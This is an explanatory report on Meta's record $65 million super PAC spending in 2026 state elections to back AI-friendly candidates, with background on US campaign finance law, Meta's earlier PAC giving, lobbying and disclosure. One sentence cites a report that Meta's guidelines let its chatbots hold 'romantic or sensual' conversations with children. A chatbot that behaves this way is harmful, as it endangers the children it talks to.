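# Meta's shift from cautious political giving to record election spending on AI

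## What did Meta do, and what kinds of political money are involved?

In February 2026 Meta Platforms, which owns Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp, began spending a $65 million budget on elections for state office in the United States. It backed candidates it considered friendly to the artificial intelligence (AI) industry, starting with Republicans in Texas and Democrats in Illinois. Meta had never put so much money into elections. Until then, it had been "cautious about campaign engagements," according to a New York Times article quoted that month by the progressive news site Common Dreams. It had made small donations through a corporate committee and given to presidential inaugurations.

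Meta committed $20 million to a group for California in August 2025 and $45 million to a national one in September, months before the Times story appeared in February 2026. The amounts became public gradually. Engadget's *Meta is launching a California super PAC* reported only a budget in the tens of millions, because nobody had disclosed an exact figure. By February 2, 2026, about two weeks before the Times story, AllSides' *Meta drops $65 million into super PACs to boost tech-friendly state candidates* (2026) described the full amount as already in the two groups.

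Two more groups became publicly known in February, the Forge the Future Project for Republicans and Making Our Tomorrow for Democrats, and the first substantial spending came with them. Both groups had existed for slightly longer. ProPublica's *Forge the Future Project*, an entry in its database of political groups, includes a tax filing for November 20 to December 31, 2025, that shows no money received or spent. Over the next three months the group took in $2.75 million and spent $1.36 million. By August 2026, Meta's groups had refunded $25 million to the company.

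Common Dreams also reported that the two new groups would work on congressional races in Illinois and Texas, a mistake that other press accounts made too. Meta's page about its political activity describes all four groups as supporting state candidates, and Forge the Future's purpose on file is to support or oppose candidates for state and local office. The mistake is understandable, because 2026 was a midterm year and the same article covered attacks on a New York congressional candidate by Leading the Future, a super PAC backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. But federal and state races have different rules, and Meta's plan is hard to understand without knowing them.

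### Corporate PACs, super PACs and 527s

A company may not give its own money to a candidate for Congress or the presidency, but it may set up a corporate PAC (political action committee), which collects money from people connected with the company and passes it on. Political Law Briefing's *Forming a corporate political action committee* explains that the company manages the PAC, but the money has to come from voluntary gifts of at most $5,000 per person per year. The PAC may solicit only a "restricted class", which for a corporation means roughly its shareholders and its managerial and professional staff, according to *Understanding the restricted class for solicitations* (2025) from the Federal Election Commission (FEC), the agency that enforces federal campaign finance law. Meta has had a corporate PAC since 2011, originally named Facebook, Inc. PAC.

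The PAC's donations to candidates are also capped. An established PAC that supports several candidates may give each of them up to $5,000 per election, according to the FEC's *Contribution limits for 2025–2026* (2025). Primary and general elections count separately, so a candidate for Congress can normally get at most $10,000 from Meta's PAC over a campaign.

A super PAC has no such caps. It may take any amount from a person, a company or a union, and spend any amount, but it may not give to candidates at all, according to the FEC's *Limits on contributions made by nonconnected PACs*. Instead, it makes independent expenditures, which USAFacts' *Citizens United v. FEC definition* describes as spending on advertising and similar messages for or against a candidate, without coordinating with the campaign that benefits. For example, a super PAC can mail voters praise for a candidate but cannot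 work out with the campaign what the mailers should say.

A "527 organization" is named after the section of the tax code that exempts from tax groups whose main purpose is to influence who wins public office. That section covers almost every political committee, but people usually use "527" to mean a group that reports to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) instead of the FEC. According to ProPublica, these groups report their contributions and spending monthly or quarterly in election years and sometimes only twice a year otherwise.

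A group can operate as a super PAC and file as a 527. Strictly speaking, "super PAC" refers to committees that register with the FEC, but journalists also use it for Meta's groups because they too take unlimited company money and use it for independent spending.

### How company money got in

Until 2010, federal law barred companies from spending their own money on ads urging people to vote for or against a federal candidate. Citizens United, a nonprofit corporation, had made a film about Hillary Clinton and wanted to pay cable companies to offer it on demand just before the 2008 primaries. It sued because it feared prosecution. On January 21, 2010, the Supreme Court struck down the ban.

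The reasoning relies on a distinction from an older case, *Buckley v. Valeo*. A gift to a candidate is more likely to buy a promise than money spent without the candidate's involvement, which leaves less room for a bargain. In its summary of the later case, the FEC quotes the Court's conclusion that independent expenditures, including corporate ones, "do not give rise to corruption or the appearance of corruption". One can doubt that premise, since a legislator can surely notice who paid for the ads, but the rest of the system depends on it. The Court kept the ban on corporate gifts to candidates and upheld the rules that require spenders to identify themselves.

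Two months later, on March 26, a federal appeals court in Washington went further and struck down the federal $5,000 cap on what each founder of SpeechNow.org could give to the group, a 527 created to pool their money for election ads. A lower court had found the cap reasonable, pointing to the 527s of the 2004 election, which had spent millions while keeping close ties to the parties. It called such groups potential "conduits for corruption". According to the FEC's account of the ruling, the appeals court held that if independent spending cannot corrupt, neither can contributions to a group that only spends independently.

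Super PACs funded by companies came from an FEC advisory opinion as well as these two decisions, which usually get the credit. *Citizens United* was about a corporation's own spending, and SpeechNow planned to take money only from individuals. A committee named Commonsense Ten then asked the FEC whether it could accept unlimited sums from corporations and unions as well. In *AO 2010-11*, dated July 22, 2010, the commission agreed that it could.

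The route had been open for fifteen years when Meta took it in August 2025, so no change in federal campaign law prompted the company to act then.

### What Texas, Illinois and California allow

Congress sets the rules for contributions to federal candidates, and each state sets its own for candidates for governor and the legislature. The National Conference of State Legislatures' survey *State Limits on Contributions to Candidates* (2025) shows that a company may give a state candidate any amount in Virginia or Oregon but nothing in Pennsylvania or Texas. No state may ban independent spending by companies, because the First Amendment protects it.

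| Office | Most a company may give a candidate | Most a company may give an independent-spending group |
|---|---|---|
| US Congress | Nothing (its PAC may give $5,000 per election) | No limit |
| Texas Legislature | Nothing | No limit |
| Illinois General Assembly | $14,600 per election | No limit |
| California Legislature | $5,900 per election | No limit |

The contrast is sharpest in Texas, where an individual may give a candidate any amount but a corporation may give nothing. After *Citizens United*, the Texas Ethics Commission acknowledged in *Advisory Opinion EAO 489* (2010) that it could no longer stop companies from making "direct campaign expenditures", the Texas name for independent ones. Later opinions have modified or replaced that one, but the commission restated the basic rule in *Ethics Advisory Opinion No. 628* (2025), issued in the same month that Meta launched its national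 group. A state law, *Texas Statutes § 253.105 Contributions to Direct Expenditure Only Committees*, also lets a company fund a committee that makes only such expenditures, provided no candidate or officeholder controls it. However, the commission's *Advisory Opinion EAO 574* (2022) treats an ad that a company coordinates with a candidate as a campaign contribution, so the company may not spend any amount on it.

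Illinois lets companies give directly, within a limit that rises with inflation. Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Limitations on campaign contributions*, once independent spending for or against one candidate passes $100,000 in a legislative race or $250,000 in a statewide race, the State Board of Elections posts a notice and the contribution limits disappear for every candidate in that race. The rule is presumably meant to let the candidate under attack catch up, but the candidate the outside group favors can also collect unlimited contributions, including from a company whose funding of that group helped lift the limits. NPR Illinois' *Donation Limits Lifted In Some Illinois House Contests* (2018) reported several cases in a single primary season.

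California lets a company give up to $5,900 per election to a candidate for the legislature and up to $39,200 to a candidate for governor, according to *State Contribution Limits and Voluntary Expenditure Ceilings*, from the state's regulator, the Fair Political Practices Commission (FPPC). A company may also give up to $9,800 a year to a committee that donates to state candidates. That limit doesn't apply to money the committee spends without giving it to candidates.

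### Why state races, and why before the primaries

Meta's PAC can give a candidate for Congress at most $5,000 for a primary. Super PACs have no limit on how much they can spend on a race, so Meta's groups could legally have spent all $65 million on a single state legislative seat.

A more realistic yardstick is California's voluntary spending ceiling for candidates, which the FPPC puts at $784,000 for a primary for the Assembly, the lower house. A super PAC that matched this sum in one district would spend about 157 times what Meta's PAC could give a congressional candidate for a primary. Doing the same in all 80 Assembly districts would cost $62.7 million, which is still within Meta's budget. This comparison is rough, because the ceiling is a legal figure rather than a measured average and candidates are free to ignore it. But the comparison is hardly unfair to California, where campaigns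 are expensive.

District size explains much of this. A congressional district holds about 760,000 people, while a California Assembly district holds nearly 500,000, a Texas House district fewer than 200,000 and an Illinois House district about 110,000. Reaching fewer voters takes fewer mailers and ads. State legislative candidates also tend to get little news coverage, and many voters could not name their representative, so a few mailers may provide most of what a household learns about a race. Meta's budget was 650 times the $100,000 in outside money that Illinois lawmakers treated as enough to upset the normal terms of a race.

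Political money often matters most in primaries. Many districts lean so far toward one party that whoever wins its nomination takes the seat. Fewer people vote in primaries, and all the candidates on a party's ballot share the same party label, so voters lack the cue that most of them rely on in November. A company that wants allies in the Texas Legislature, where Republicans hold the majority, mostly has to choose among Republicans, while in Illinois it has to choose among Democrats. This is why Meta has a separate group for each party.

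The timing also fits the primary calendar. Texas held its primary on March 3, 2026, and Illinois on March 17, so February was the last full month to reach voters in either state. California held its primary in June. All candidates there appear on one ballot, and the top two advance to November regardless of party. Two Democrats can therefore face each other in both rounds, and a group that backs one of them may have to pay for both.

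## How did Meta use money in politics before it had super PACs?

Meta was cautious in giving to candidates, but not in its political spending as a whole. In 2024 the company's PAC spent $172,208, according to ProPublica's *Meta Platforms, Inc. Pac*. That year Meta spent $24.4 million on federal lobbying, about 140 times as much, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta, TikTok Fuel Advocacy As Lobbies Eye New Tax, Trade Fights* (2025). Lobbying means paying people to argue a company's case to legislators and officials. Federal law requires companies to disclose what they spend on it but sets no limit.

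Most of Meta's money went toward influencing people who already held office. The company rarely tried to change who held it.

### The corporate PAC

The PAC's spending peaked in the 2018 midterm cycle and had fallen by more than half by the 2024 one.

| Two-year cycle | Raised | Spent |
|---|---|---|
| 2013–14 | $547,071 | $484,754 |
| 2015–16 | $639,367 | $675,628 |
| 2017–18 | $700,044 | $721,756 |
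| 2019–20 | $564,146 | $566,895 |
| 2021–22 | Incomplete | At least $266,000 |
| 2023–24 | About $342,000 | About $334,000 |

The figures come from ProPublica's *Facebook Inc. PAC* and its entries for later cycles. For the last two cycles, ProPublica's headline totals cover only the second year, so the 2023–24 figure is the sum of the individual reports. The 2021–22 figure is a minimum. It combines the $149,012 that ProPublica gives for 2022, $28,500 from September 2021, and about $89,000 that the PAC must have spent in the last three months of 2021, because its cash balance fell by that much.

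The PAC spent about $3 million over these twelve years. Meta put about twenty times that amount into its super PACs in August and September 2025.

Federal rules for corporate PACs explain part of the gap, but Meta's PAC also gave much less than the caps allowed. *Meta Platforms, Inc*, an online tally by contributions.fyi, lists $663,200 in gifts to 148 current members of Congress from 2021 to 2026. Over that whole period, the median Democratic recipient got $3,000 and the median Republican got $2,500, though the PAC could have given a candidate $10,000 in a single campaign. Pete Aguilar, a House Democrat from California, got the most, $15,000.

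That tally is plausible given the federal filings, which show at least roughly $600,000 in spending for 2021 through 2024 alone. But it undercounts the PAC's giving because it leaves out candidates who lost or have since left Congress, as well as party committees. For example, Citation Needed, which tracks donations by companies and their executives, lists three $15,000 gifts from Meta to the Democrats' Senate campaign committee in 2025 and 2026. Those presumably came from the PAC, since the company itself isn't allowed to make them.

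Republicans received 52% of the $663,200 and Democrats 46%. Democrats received slightly more in the House, and Republicans clearly more in the Senate. Meta's published criteria for choosing federal candidates include "political balance," agreement with the company's views and business interests, Meta's presence in the candidate's state or district, and the candidate's chance of working on issues that matter to the company.

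The PAC's giving was less evenly split between the parties in 2020. Shortly before that year's election, MapLight, a group that tracks money in politics, found that only five of the PAC's 23 largest recipients were Republicans. However, the PAC gave the most to Steve Scalise, then the second-ranking House Republican, who had claimed that Facebook's algorithm held back conservative posts. It also gave $6,000 to Christopher Coons, a Democratic senator who had warned the company that it might face regulation. Every recipient in that cycle was an incumbent. Facebook presumably funded sitting members of both parties, including its critics, to get a hearing from whoever was in power.

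MapLight also reported a steep drop in the PAC's spending, from $459,000 in the 2018 cycle to $239,000 in the 2020 cycle, but the 2020 cycle wasn't over yet. ProPublica's *Facebook Inc. Pac* lists total spending of $566,895 for the full 2020 cycle, 21% less than its total for 2018. MapLight's numbers are also lower for earlier years ($519,000 for 2016, compared with ProPublica's $675,628), probably because MapLight counted only gifts to federal candidates.

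Five days after the Capitol attack of January 6, 2021, Facebook said it was pausing all PAC contributions "for at least the current quarter," according to SiliconANGLE's *Facebook and other big tech firms halt political spending* (2021). The PAC's board later decided to resume giving, but not to members of Congress who had voted against certifying the 2020 election, as BuzzFeed News' *Facebook Is Resuming Political Contributions* reported from an internal announcement. The PAC was spending again by September, according to ProPublica's *Facebook Inc. Pac OCT MONTHLY* (2021). The five Republicans among the PAC's fifteen largest recipients since 2021 all voted to certify.

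Ruling out so many Republicans may have reduced the PAC's later spending, but it would not directly explain why the PAC also raised less. It raised about $342,000 in 2023–24, compared with $564,146 in 2019–20. According to ProPublica's record of its filings, the PAC had $100,179 in the bank at the end of January 2025.

### Conventions, an inauguration and a ballroom

Meta may use its own money for some political purposes that don't involve federal candidates. In 2016 it gave more than $1 million to the host committee of each party's national convention, according to Fortune's *Meta donates $1 million to Donald Trump's inaugural fund* (2024), a Bloomberg story. Those gifts alone came to three times what the PAC spent in that cycle. For the next eight years the company gave only modest sums to a few state-level committees and candidates. (contributions.fyi also lists $225,000 to a group it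 calls "Dlga", apparently the Democratic Lieutenant Governors Association.)

In December 2024 Meta confirmed that it had given $1 million to President-elect Donald Trump's second inaugural fund. This is the only such gift reported in the coverage, although the Times refers to "presidential inaugurations" in the plural. Facebook gave nothing to Trump's first inauguration in 2017 or Joe Biden's in 2021, according to ABC News' *Meta donates $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund*, and Barack Obama refused corporate money in 2009. That leaves Obama's second inauguration, in 2013, as the only possible earlier occasion.

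Other technology companies did donate to inaugurations. Google gave $285,000 to each of the 2017 and 2021 inaugurations, and Microsoft gave $500,000 to each, after giving $1 million in 2013. TheWrap's *Meta Donates $1 Million to Trump's 2025 Inauguration* described Meta's gift as a break with at least a decade of company policy, though skipping two inaugurations doesn't prove that Facebook had a policy against donating.

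The gift followed a November dinner between Trump and Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, at Trump's Mar-a-Lago club. Facebook had suspended Trump's accounts after January 6, and in March 2024 Trump had called the company the "enemy of the people."

On January 29, 2025, nine days after the inauguration, Meta announced that it was settling a lawsuit Trump had brought against it in 2021. It reportedly agreed to pay $25 million, of which $22 million would go to a fund for Trump's presidential library, according to a March 2026 letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). Because this was a legal settlement, it doesn't belong in a total of political donations, but it sent far more money to one of the president's projects than Meta's inaugural gift had.

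Meta then donated to the ballroom that Trump is adding to the White House. TheWrap's *Apple, Amazon Donate to New White House Ballroom* reported that Meta was on the donor list the White House released in October 2025. Some accounts put its gift at $5 million, but that figure is less certain than the gift itself. By April 2026, the project had 37 donors and a $400 million price, according to *Meet all 37 White House ballroom donors funding the $400 million build* (Paoli, 2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Dave Min led a group of lawmakers who asked Meta and six other companies whether they expected anything in return. All seven had antitrust matters pending before the administration, according to Warren's office.

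Meta's restraint was already weakening in December 2024, eight months before it funded its first super PAC. The early signs were gifts that pleased a president after the election, too late to affect the result.

### What executives and employees gave

Meta states that the political preferences of its executives, directors and employees do not influence PAC or company contributions. The PAC's nearly even split between the parties fits that claim. Meta's employees, by contrast, gave $4.7 million in the 2024 cycle, and 80% of it backed Democrats, according to Fortune's article on the inaugural gift.

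Sheryl Sandberg, the chief operating officer until 2022, was the largest individual donor at Facebook in the 2020 cycle. MapLight counted 116 donations from her totaling more than $319,000, all to Democrats, which was more than it had counted for the entire company PAC at that point. She gave 42 candidates the individual maximum of $5,600, which covered a primary and a general election.

Zuckerberg has mostly avoided giving to candidates. Fortune (2024) called him "notably absent" among Silicon Valley's individual political donors, because the money had gone through the company's PAC over the previous four years. Citation Needed lists a gift of $5,000, the yearly maximum, from Zuckerberg to the PAC on January 6, 2026. Joel Kaplan, who leads Meta's policy work, had given the same amount three weeks earlier.

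The one earlier venture into outside spending came in 2014, when a political committee affiliated with Zuckerberg spent almost $1 million supporting Jeanne Shaheen, a Democratic senator from New Hampshire, according to MapLight. It is the closest precedent for Meta's super PACs, although the race was federal and the committee was tied to Zuckerberg personally.

Zuckerberg's largest intervention came in 2020, when he and his wife, Priscilla Chan, donated more than $400 million to nonprofits, which passed it on as grants to election offices so that people could vote during the pandemic. The money did not support a candidate, and it was the couple's own, so it should not count as Meta's spending. The donation was more than six times what Meta later put into its super PACs. Trump called the effort a plot, and 28 states later barred private funding of election administration. In April 2022 a spokesman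 said Zuckerberg would make no more such grants. The reaction may well have made Meta warier of elections too.

### Lobbying in Washington and the states

Facebook hired its first federal lobbyists in 2009. It spent about $8.7 million on federal lobbying in 2016 and $16.7 million in 2019, according to MapLight. In *Armies of Lobbyists Helped Big Tech Rack up Victories*, Issue One, a group that campaigns for political reform, used federal disclosures to calculate that Meta spent $26.29 million in 2025, its highest annual total ever. That was more than a third of the $71 million spent by the eight large technology companies Issue One compared. Alphabet, which owns Google and had about twice Meta's revenue, spent $16.62 million.

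Between 2016 and 2024, Meta's annual lobbying spending nearly tripled, while its PAC's spending per cycle fell by half. MapLight interpreted the early part of this pattern as a decision to rely on Washington insiders to fend off regulation. That seems right, though lobbying is also easier to increase because a company can pay for it directly, without asking its employees for donations.

Much of the money pays for lobbyists who used to work in government. Meta had 89 federal lobbyists in 2025, about one for every six members of Congress. Contributions.fyi found 71 Meta lobbyists who listed earlier jobs in Congress or the executive branch on filings from January 2025 through September 2026. In late 2025, Meta's lobbying covered issues including children's online safety, AI regulation and exports of AI chips, according to Axios' *Meta outspends Big Tech peers on lobbying again* (2026).

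Meta kept its lobbying spending nearly level while it also spent on elections. It spent about $19 million on lobbying in the first nine months of 2026, compared with $19.8 million in the same months of 2025. The 2026 total includes $7.1 million in the first quarter, according to Fortune (2026), and nearly $6 million in the second, according to Issue One. *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (Gold, 2026) reports $5.9 million for the third quarter, when Meta again spent more on lobbying than any other large technology company.

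State lobbying is harder to add up, since each state keeps its own records. The amounts vary enormously. In Minnesota, Meta reported between $60,000 and $80,000 a year from 2020 to 2025, according to State Disclosure Platform's *Meta Platforms, Inc*. In California it spent at least $4.6 million in 2025 alone, far more than in any other year since it began lobbying there in 2010, as Route Fifty's *Tech giants are spending more than ever to shape California politics* (2026) reported. That article, originally from the news site CalMatters, also describes quieter ways of building relationships with state officials:

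- Meta made 34 payments, worth $1,245,000, to nonprofits at the request of California officials. Governor Gavin Newsom and legislators of both parties were among those who asked. California calls these "behested payments", and the money goes to the nonprofit instead of the official's campaign. A spokesperson for Newsom said such gifts do not influence the governor's decisions.
- It gave the California Democratic Party $150,000 and donated up to $5,900 each to 20 sitting legislators from both parties.

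The donations to legislators followed the PAC's old pattern of modest sums for incumbents in both parties, and totaled at most $118,000. Meta made them about a month after it put $20 million into its own California super PAC, so it continued this kind of giving after it began funding super PACs.

### American Edge

Meta also paid for political advertising through the American Edge Project, a nonprofit incorporated in late 2019 that campaigns against regulation of the technology industry. Nonprofits of its type do not have to name their donors publicly. A Facebook spokesperson confirmed in May 2020 that the company was contributing, but did not make clear how much.

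Tax filings show that American Edge received a single $4 million donation between December 2019 and October 2020. Campaign for Accountability's *How Facebook-Funded American Edge Project Spends its Millions* inferred that Facebook was its only funder. The inference is reasonable, although Facebook could in theory have promised money in May and paid it after October.

In the next financial year, American Edge received $34 million from one anonymous donor. A person who works with the group told CNBC that the donor was Facebook, according to an account on Newsio. An unnamed source is weaker evidence than a disclosure, but the claim fits what Facebook had already confirmed. If the claim is correct, Facebook gave American Edge more in that year than it has ever spent on federal lobbying in a year, and about eleven times what its PAC spent from 2013 through 2024.

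American Edge's first ad, in August 2020, was an uplifting message about how technology had kept Americans connected that year and didn't mention policy, according to Tech Transparency Project's *Funding the Fight Against Antitrust*. The group later fought antitrust bills that would have placed tighter rules on large technology companies. In 2024 it turned to AI, and Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* reported on its campaign that November. Meta's list of outside groups it worked with in 2025 still includes American Edge, along with well over a hundred chambers of commerce, trade associations and think tanks, among them the conservative Federalist Society and the liberal American Constitution Society. The list gives no amounts.

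Meta's funding of American Edge makes it hard to describe the company as cautious about political influence in general. By 2021 Meta had very probably given the group $38 million, more than half of its later super PAC budget, for public ads meant to sway legislators. Those ads were about bills, and a legislator who ignored them faced some bad publicity. Opposing a super PAC carries a greater risk, because it may fund a challenger in the legislator's next primary. Meta largely stayed out of election spending of that kind until 2025, even while it outspent every other large technology company on lobbying.

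## How was the $65 million organized, and could voters see who was paying?

Meta funded its four committees by giving money to two of them. In August 2025 it gave $20 million to Mobilizing Economic Transformation Across (Meta) California, or META California. On September 24 it gave $45 million to a national group, the American Technology Excellence Project, according to *California*, ProPublica's page on political groups based in that state. The Forge the Future Project, for Republicans, and Making Our Tomorrow, for Democrats, then drew on that $45 million. The four committees therefore share $65 million, and adding up what each received would count some of the money twice.

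| Committee | Money received | Source of the money | Who runs it |
|---|---|---|---|
| META California | $20 million | Meta | Brian Rice and Greg Maurer, Meta vice presidents |
| American Technology Excellence Project | $45 million | Meta | Brian Baker, a Republican strategist, and Hilltop Public Solutions, a Democratic consulting firm |
| Forge the Future Project | $2.75 million by March 31, 2026 | The national group | Khaki Brownlow, treasurer |
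| Making Our Tomorrow | $2.75 million by March 31, 2026 | The national group | Brian Rice, chair; Nhi Pham, treasurer |

The national group transferred only about an eighth of its money in this period. It made two payments of $2 million each on February 17, 2026, apparently one to each party's group. By the end of March, Making Our Tomorrow had spent $694,332, about half as much as the Republican group, Forge the Future, according to ProPublica's *Making Our Tomorrow* and its matching page for Forge the Future. Together, the two party groups had spent about 3% of the $65 million.

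State records are slightly confusing because they leave out the national group. Follow the Money IL's *Making Our Tomorrow*, an online copy of Illinois filings, lists a single $750,000 donation from Meta itself on February 12. In Texas, Forge the Future reported receiving $1.365 million from Meta in February, according to Brandon Waltens of the conservative news site Texas Scorecard. If Meta had paid those sums directly, its total would be about $67 million. More likely, the state filings name the original source of the money, since ProPublica credits the national group with about $6 million in donations to other political groups, which fits the full $5.5 million that the two party groups received.

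Some press accounts confused national and state budgets. *Meta launches Texas campaign to get AI-friendly Republicans elected in March primary* (Houston Chronicle, 2026) described Forge the Future as backed by a $45 million investment, but that was the national group's budget for all states combined. *Meta Pours $65 Million Into Super PACs to Influence California's Tech Policy* (Harikrishnan A, 2026) assigned the whole $65 million to California, where Meta had set aside only $20 million.

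### Why California Leads is separate

In December 2025 Meta also gave $5 million to California Leads, a committee it does not control. Google gave the same amount, and the venture capital firm of Ron Conway, a Democratic donor, also contributed. Nathan Click, a longtime adviser to Governor Gavin Newsom, helps run the committee, according to Politico's *'Woke up the sleeping giant'* (2026).

California Leads says its corporate donors will not pick candidates or shape strategy, though its staff can presumably guess what its three technology donors would like. Still, Meta cannot direct this money as it can direct the $65 million. The committee also works only on races for the legislature, while Meta had not ruled out using its own groups in the race for governor. Including California Leads would bring Meta's total commitment to $70 million.

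### Who ran the groups

Rice and Maurer, both vice presidents for public policy at Meta, are the principal officers of META California, according to Reuters. Illinois records also list Rice as chair of Making Our Tomorrow. Meta therefore put one of its own executives in formal charge of at least two of the four groups, a job that company-funded super PACs often leave to consultants.

The national group uses one consultant from each party. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, had hired Baker before the 2024 election to improve relations with Republican officials, according to a New York Times report cited by Quartz (2025). Baker said the group wanted state legislators who would "champion our tech future, not cede it to global adversaries."

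Consultants also handled the advertising. Forge the Future spent nearly all its money through FP1 Strategies, a Virginia firm. Making Our Tomorrow paid Progressive Campaign Solutions $561,032 in 39 payments between February 18 and March 9. Those payments made up all the Illinois spending it had reported by then.

Within Meta, the head of global policy oversees all political activity. A board committee of independent directors oversees the policy on political contributions, and political spending goes through the same approval process as any other company expense, according to Meta. None of this requires a shareholder vote.

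### Why Meta used separate groups for each party

Both party groups gave the IRS the same purpose: "Support or oppose the election of state and local candidates." The filings don't mention AI or political parties. On paper, either group could have backed candidates from any party, so Meta chose to divide them this way without being legally required to.

Using two groups made sense for primaries. A Republican voter in Texas may distrust a mailer from a group that also helps Democrats in Illinois, and a Democratic candidate would not want to share a sponsor with Texas Republicans. Political consultants also tend to work for only one party and are rarely much help in the other party's primaries. With two groups, Meta could hire the right people for each and keep each group's public record to one party.

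This only works up to a point, because both groups can be traced to Meta. In Illinois, Making Our Tomorrow, which was set up to look at home in a Democratic primary, supported Adam Braun for the state House. His Democratic opponent, Demi Palecek, attacked him for having the support of a "MAGA billionaire," meaning Zuckerberg. The Chicagoland Journal's *Palecek Campaign Targets Braun Over Support from MAGA billionaire Zuckerberg* reported that her campaign's press release named the group and its funder.

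Meta said it preferred to support incumbents and candidates for open seats. Of the twelve Texas Republicans whom Waltens named as beneficiaries, eight were state House incumbents defending their seats, and another, Brett Ligon, was running to replace a departing state senator. This approach carries little risk, because incumbents usually win and a company that helps them makes few enemies in the legislature it will later lobby. Meta's corporate PAC had always given in a similar way, but in much smaller sums. Many of these candidates would have won anyway, however, which limits how much the spending can change.

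### Why Meta did not join the industry's super PAC

Leading the Future, the super PAC network backed by Andreessen Horowitz, became public at almost the same time as META California and had similar aims. In *Meta created its own super PAC to politically kneecap its AI rivals*, Nguyen (2025) asked several people why Meta did not donate to Leading the Future instead.

Saurav Ghosh of the Campaign Legal Center, which works on campaign finance law, said that Meta could still bring in partners but would give up control. Sacha Haworth, director of the Tech Oversight Project, which criticizes large technology companies, suspected that nobody had invited Meta, because Zuckerberg had tried to hire away so many of its rivals' researchers. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, an AI safety organization, agreed that was likely but said Zuckerberg may simply prefer to work alone.

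Control seems the better explanation. Marc Andreessen, the co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has been on Meta's board since 2008, according to Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), so Meta already had a way to reach Leading the Future. Meta also had its own reasons to be selective about candidates. In Axios' *Meta launches super PAC to fight AI regulation*, Meta spokesperson Rachel Holland said the national group aimed to defend American technology companies, promote AI progress, and put parents in charge of how their children use apps and AI. Leading the Future's other donors had much less at stake in the rules on children's apps.

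Nguyen also raised the possibility that Meta would attack candidates who favored AI but were closer to its competitors. The Texas spending shows no sign of this, since all the spending Waltens listed went to supporting candidates.

Company super PACs were unusual in 2025 but not new. Uber had several, including one in California, and Airbnb had set one up for New York City's mayoral election. Meta cited both companies as precedents, according to Fox Business' *Meta launches California Super PAC to support pro-AI policy candidates*. Neither company has nearly as much money as Meta.

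### Could voters find Meta's name?

Voters in California and Texas could easily find out that Meta was paying. META California's full name includes the company's name in parentheses, and its initials also spell "Meta." The Republican group is on file in Texas as "Forge the Future Project with Meta." The IRS record omits "with Meta," which suggests that the company added those words because of Texas's rules rather than to get attention.

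In Illinois, neither the name "Making Our Tomorrow" nor the purpose the group gave the state, to support candidates and communities, reveals Meta's involvement. But a voter who looked up the committee would have found that Meta was its only donor and a Meta executive was its chair. The committee registered on February 11, about five weeks before the primary. Capitol Fax's *Unprecedented independent expenditures in state races* (2026) identified the group as Meta's on the day before the vote.

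The national group held most of the money but was the hardest to trace. Its name does not mention Meta, and it reports to the IRS. Such groups must list donors who give more than $200, but in 2025 they had to file only two reports. Meta's September 24 donation therefore did not have to appear until January 31, 2026, four months later.

The filing then failed to appear in the IRS's online database. Harikrishnan A reported that Meta blamed technical problems and said it was submitting the filing on paper. Politico obtained the documents anyway, which made the $45 million public at the start of February. The technical problems seem to have been real. Aratani (2026), in *IRS glitch masked $51m in political donations, finance watchdog says*, found blank donor lists for several large political groups of both parties, with a note attributing them to an IRS fault. The agency had lost more than a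 quarter of its workforce. It said on February 18 that it had fixed the problem, but lists were still missing a month later. The article does not name Meta's group, and nothing suggests that Meta caused or wanted the delay.

Even a working database would not have shown voters in the first two states the national group's February transfers before their primaries. The next IRS reports, covering January through March, were due on April 15, six weeks after Texas voted and four weeks after Illinois did. The state filings therefore mattered much more.

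Meta was also slow to disclose its political spending on its own website. An earlier version of its page on political activity named only META California and the national group, while the current version names all four groups. The page links to lists of the company's contributions, but Meta updates them only twice a year.

Voters who looked could generally find out that Meta was paying. But most voters do not look up the committee behind a mailer, and few would have heard about Meta's role unless a reporter or a rival candidate told them.

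### What the advertisements said

The first Texas advertisements were digital spots for two state Senate candidates and for Kelly Hancock, who was running for comptroller, the state's chief financial officer. The Hancock spot praised his efforts to keep taxes low and improve education, according to the Houston Chronicle. It did not mention AI or data centers.

Meta told reporters that it wanted legislators who would support AI development, then paid for an ad about taxes and schools. This is the best evidence for the complaint that Meta hid its motives. A voter could know who had funded the ad and still not know what Meta wanted from Hancock. Disclosure laws do not address this because they do not require spenders to give their reasons.

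Meta can fairly say that it announced its reasons. Rice said in September 2025 that the company would support state candidates "who embrace AI development," and he had said something similar about California in August. Running an ad about taxes is also not lying about the candidate. Campaigns and outside groups usually talk about whatever will win votes, and few Republican primary voters were likely to choose a comptroller based on AI policy.

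Haworth argued that the subject of the ads did not matter. She told Nguyen that legislators are afraid of a large technology company spending huge sums "to help your opponent win," not of pro-Facebook messages in their districts. If she is right, leaving AI out of the ads makes the spending more effective, because voters respond to the ad while legislators notice who paid for it.

Meta's unpopularity as a sponsor gave critics another reason to think it would avoid talking about itself. Demand Progress' *Meta Launching Pro-AI PAC After Letting Bots Flirt with Kids* (2025) tied the California super PAC to a Reuters report that Meta's internal guidelines had let its chatbots have "romantic or sensual" conversations with children. When Nguyen asked, Meta had not decided whether to use its own social media products to promote the candidates it backed.

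### Did Meta mean to intimidate lawmakers?

META California became public in late August 2025, as the state's legislature was finishing its yearly session. Governor Newsom would soon have 30 days to sign or veto the bills it had passed, including some on AI. Haworth said the announcement "was designed for maximum intimidation." On this view, the announcement could be effective even if Meta did not spend the money.

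The timing suggests intent but doesn't prove it, since late August is also a natural time to start organizing for an election the following year. The money is a better reason for concern. META California still had about $19.7 million of its $20 million at the beginning of 2026, so legislators in difficult races had reason to wonder where it would go.

Josh Lowenthal, a Democrat in the California Assembly who had written bills to regulate social media, said at an event on children's online safety that the money "scares the shit out of me." He predicted that within three years it would become entrenched and change who sits in the legislature. Lowenthal was speaking about technology money in general, and as a legislator who had tried to regulate the industry, he had an interest in raising the alarm. But his remark is direct evidence that the spending worried at least one legislator before most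 of it had happened.

Rice described META California as a way to back candidates of either party who recognized the state's "vital role in AI development." Meta also states that it does not make campaign contributions expecting something in return. Few critics allege such an explicit bargain, and the statement doesn't address Haworth's argument that legislators would adjust their votes without being asked.

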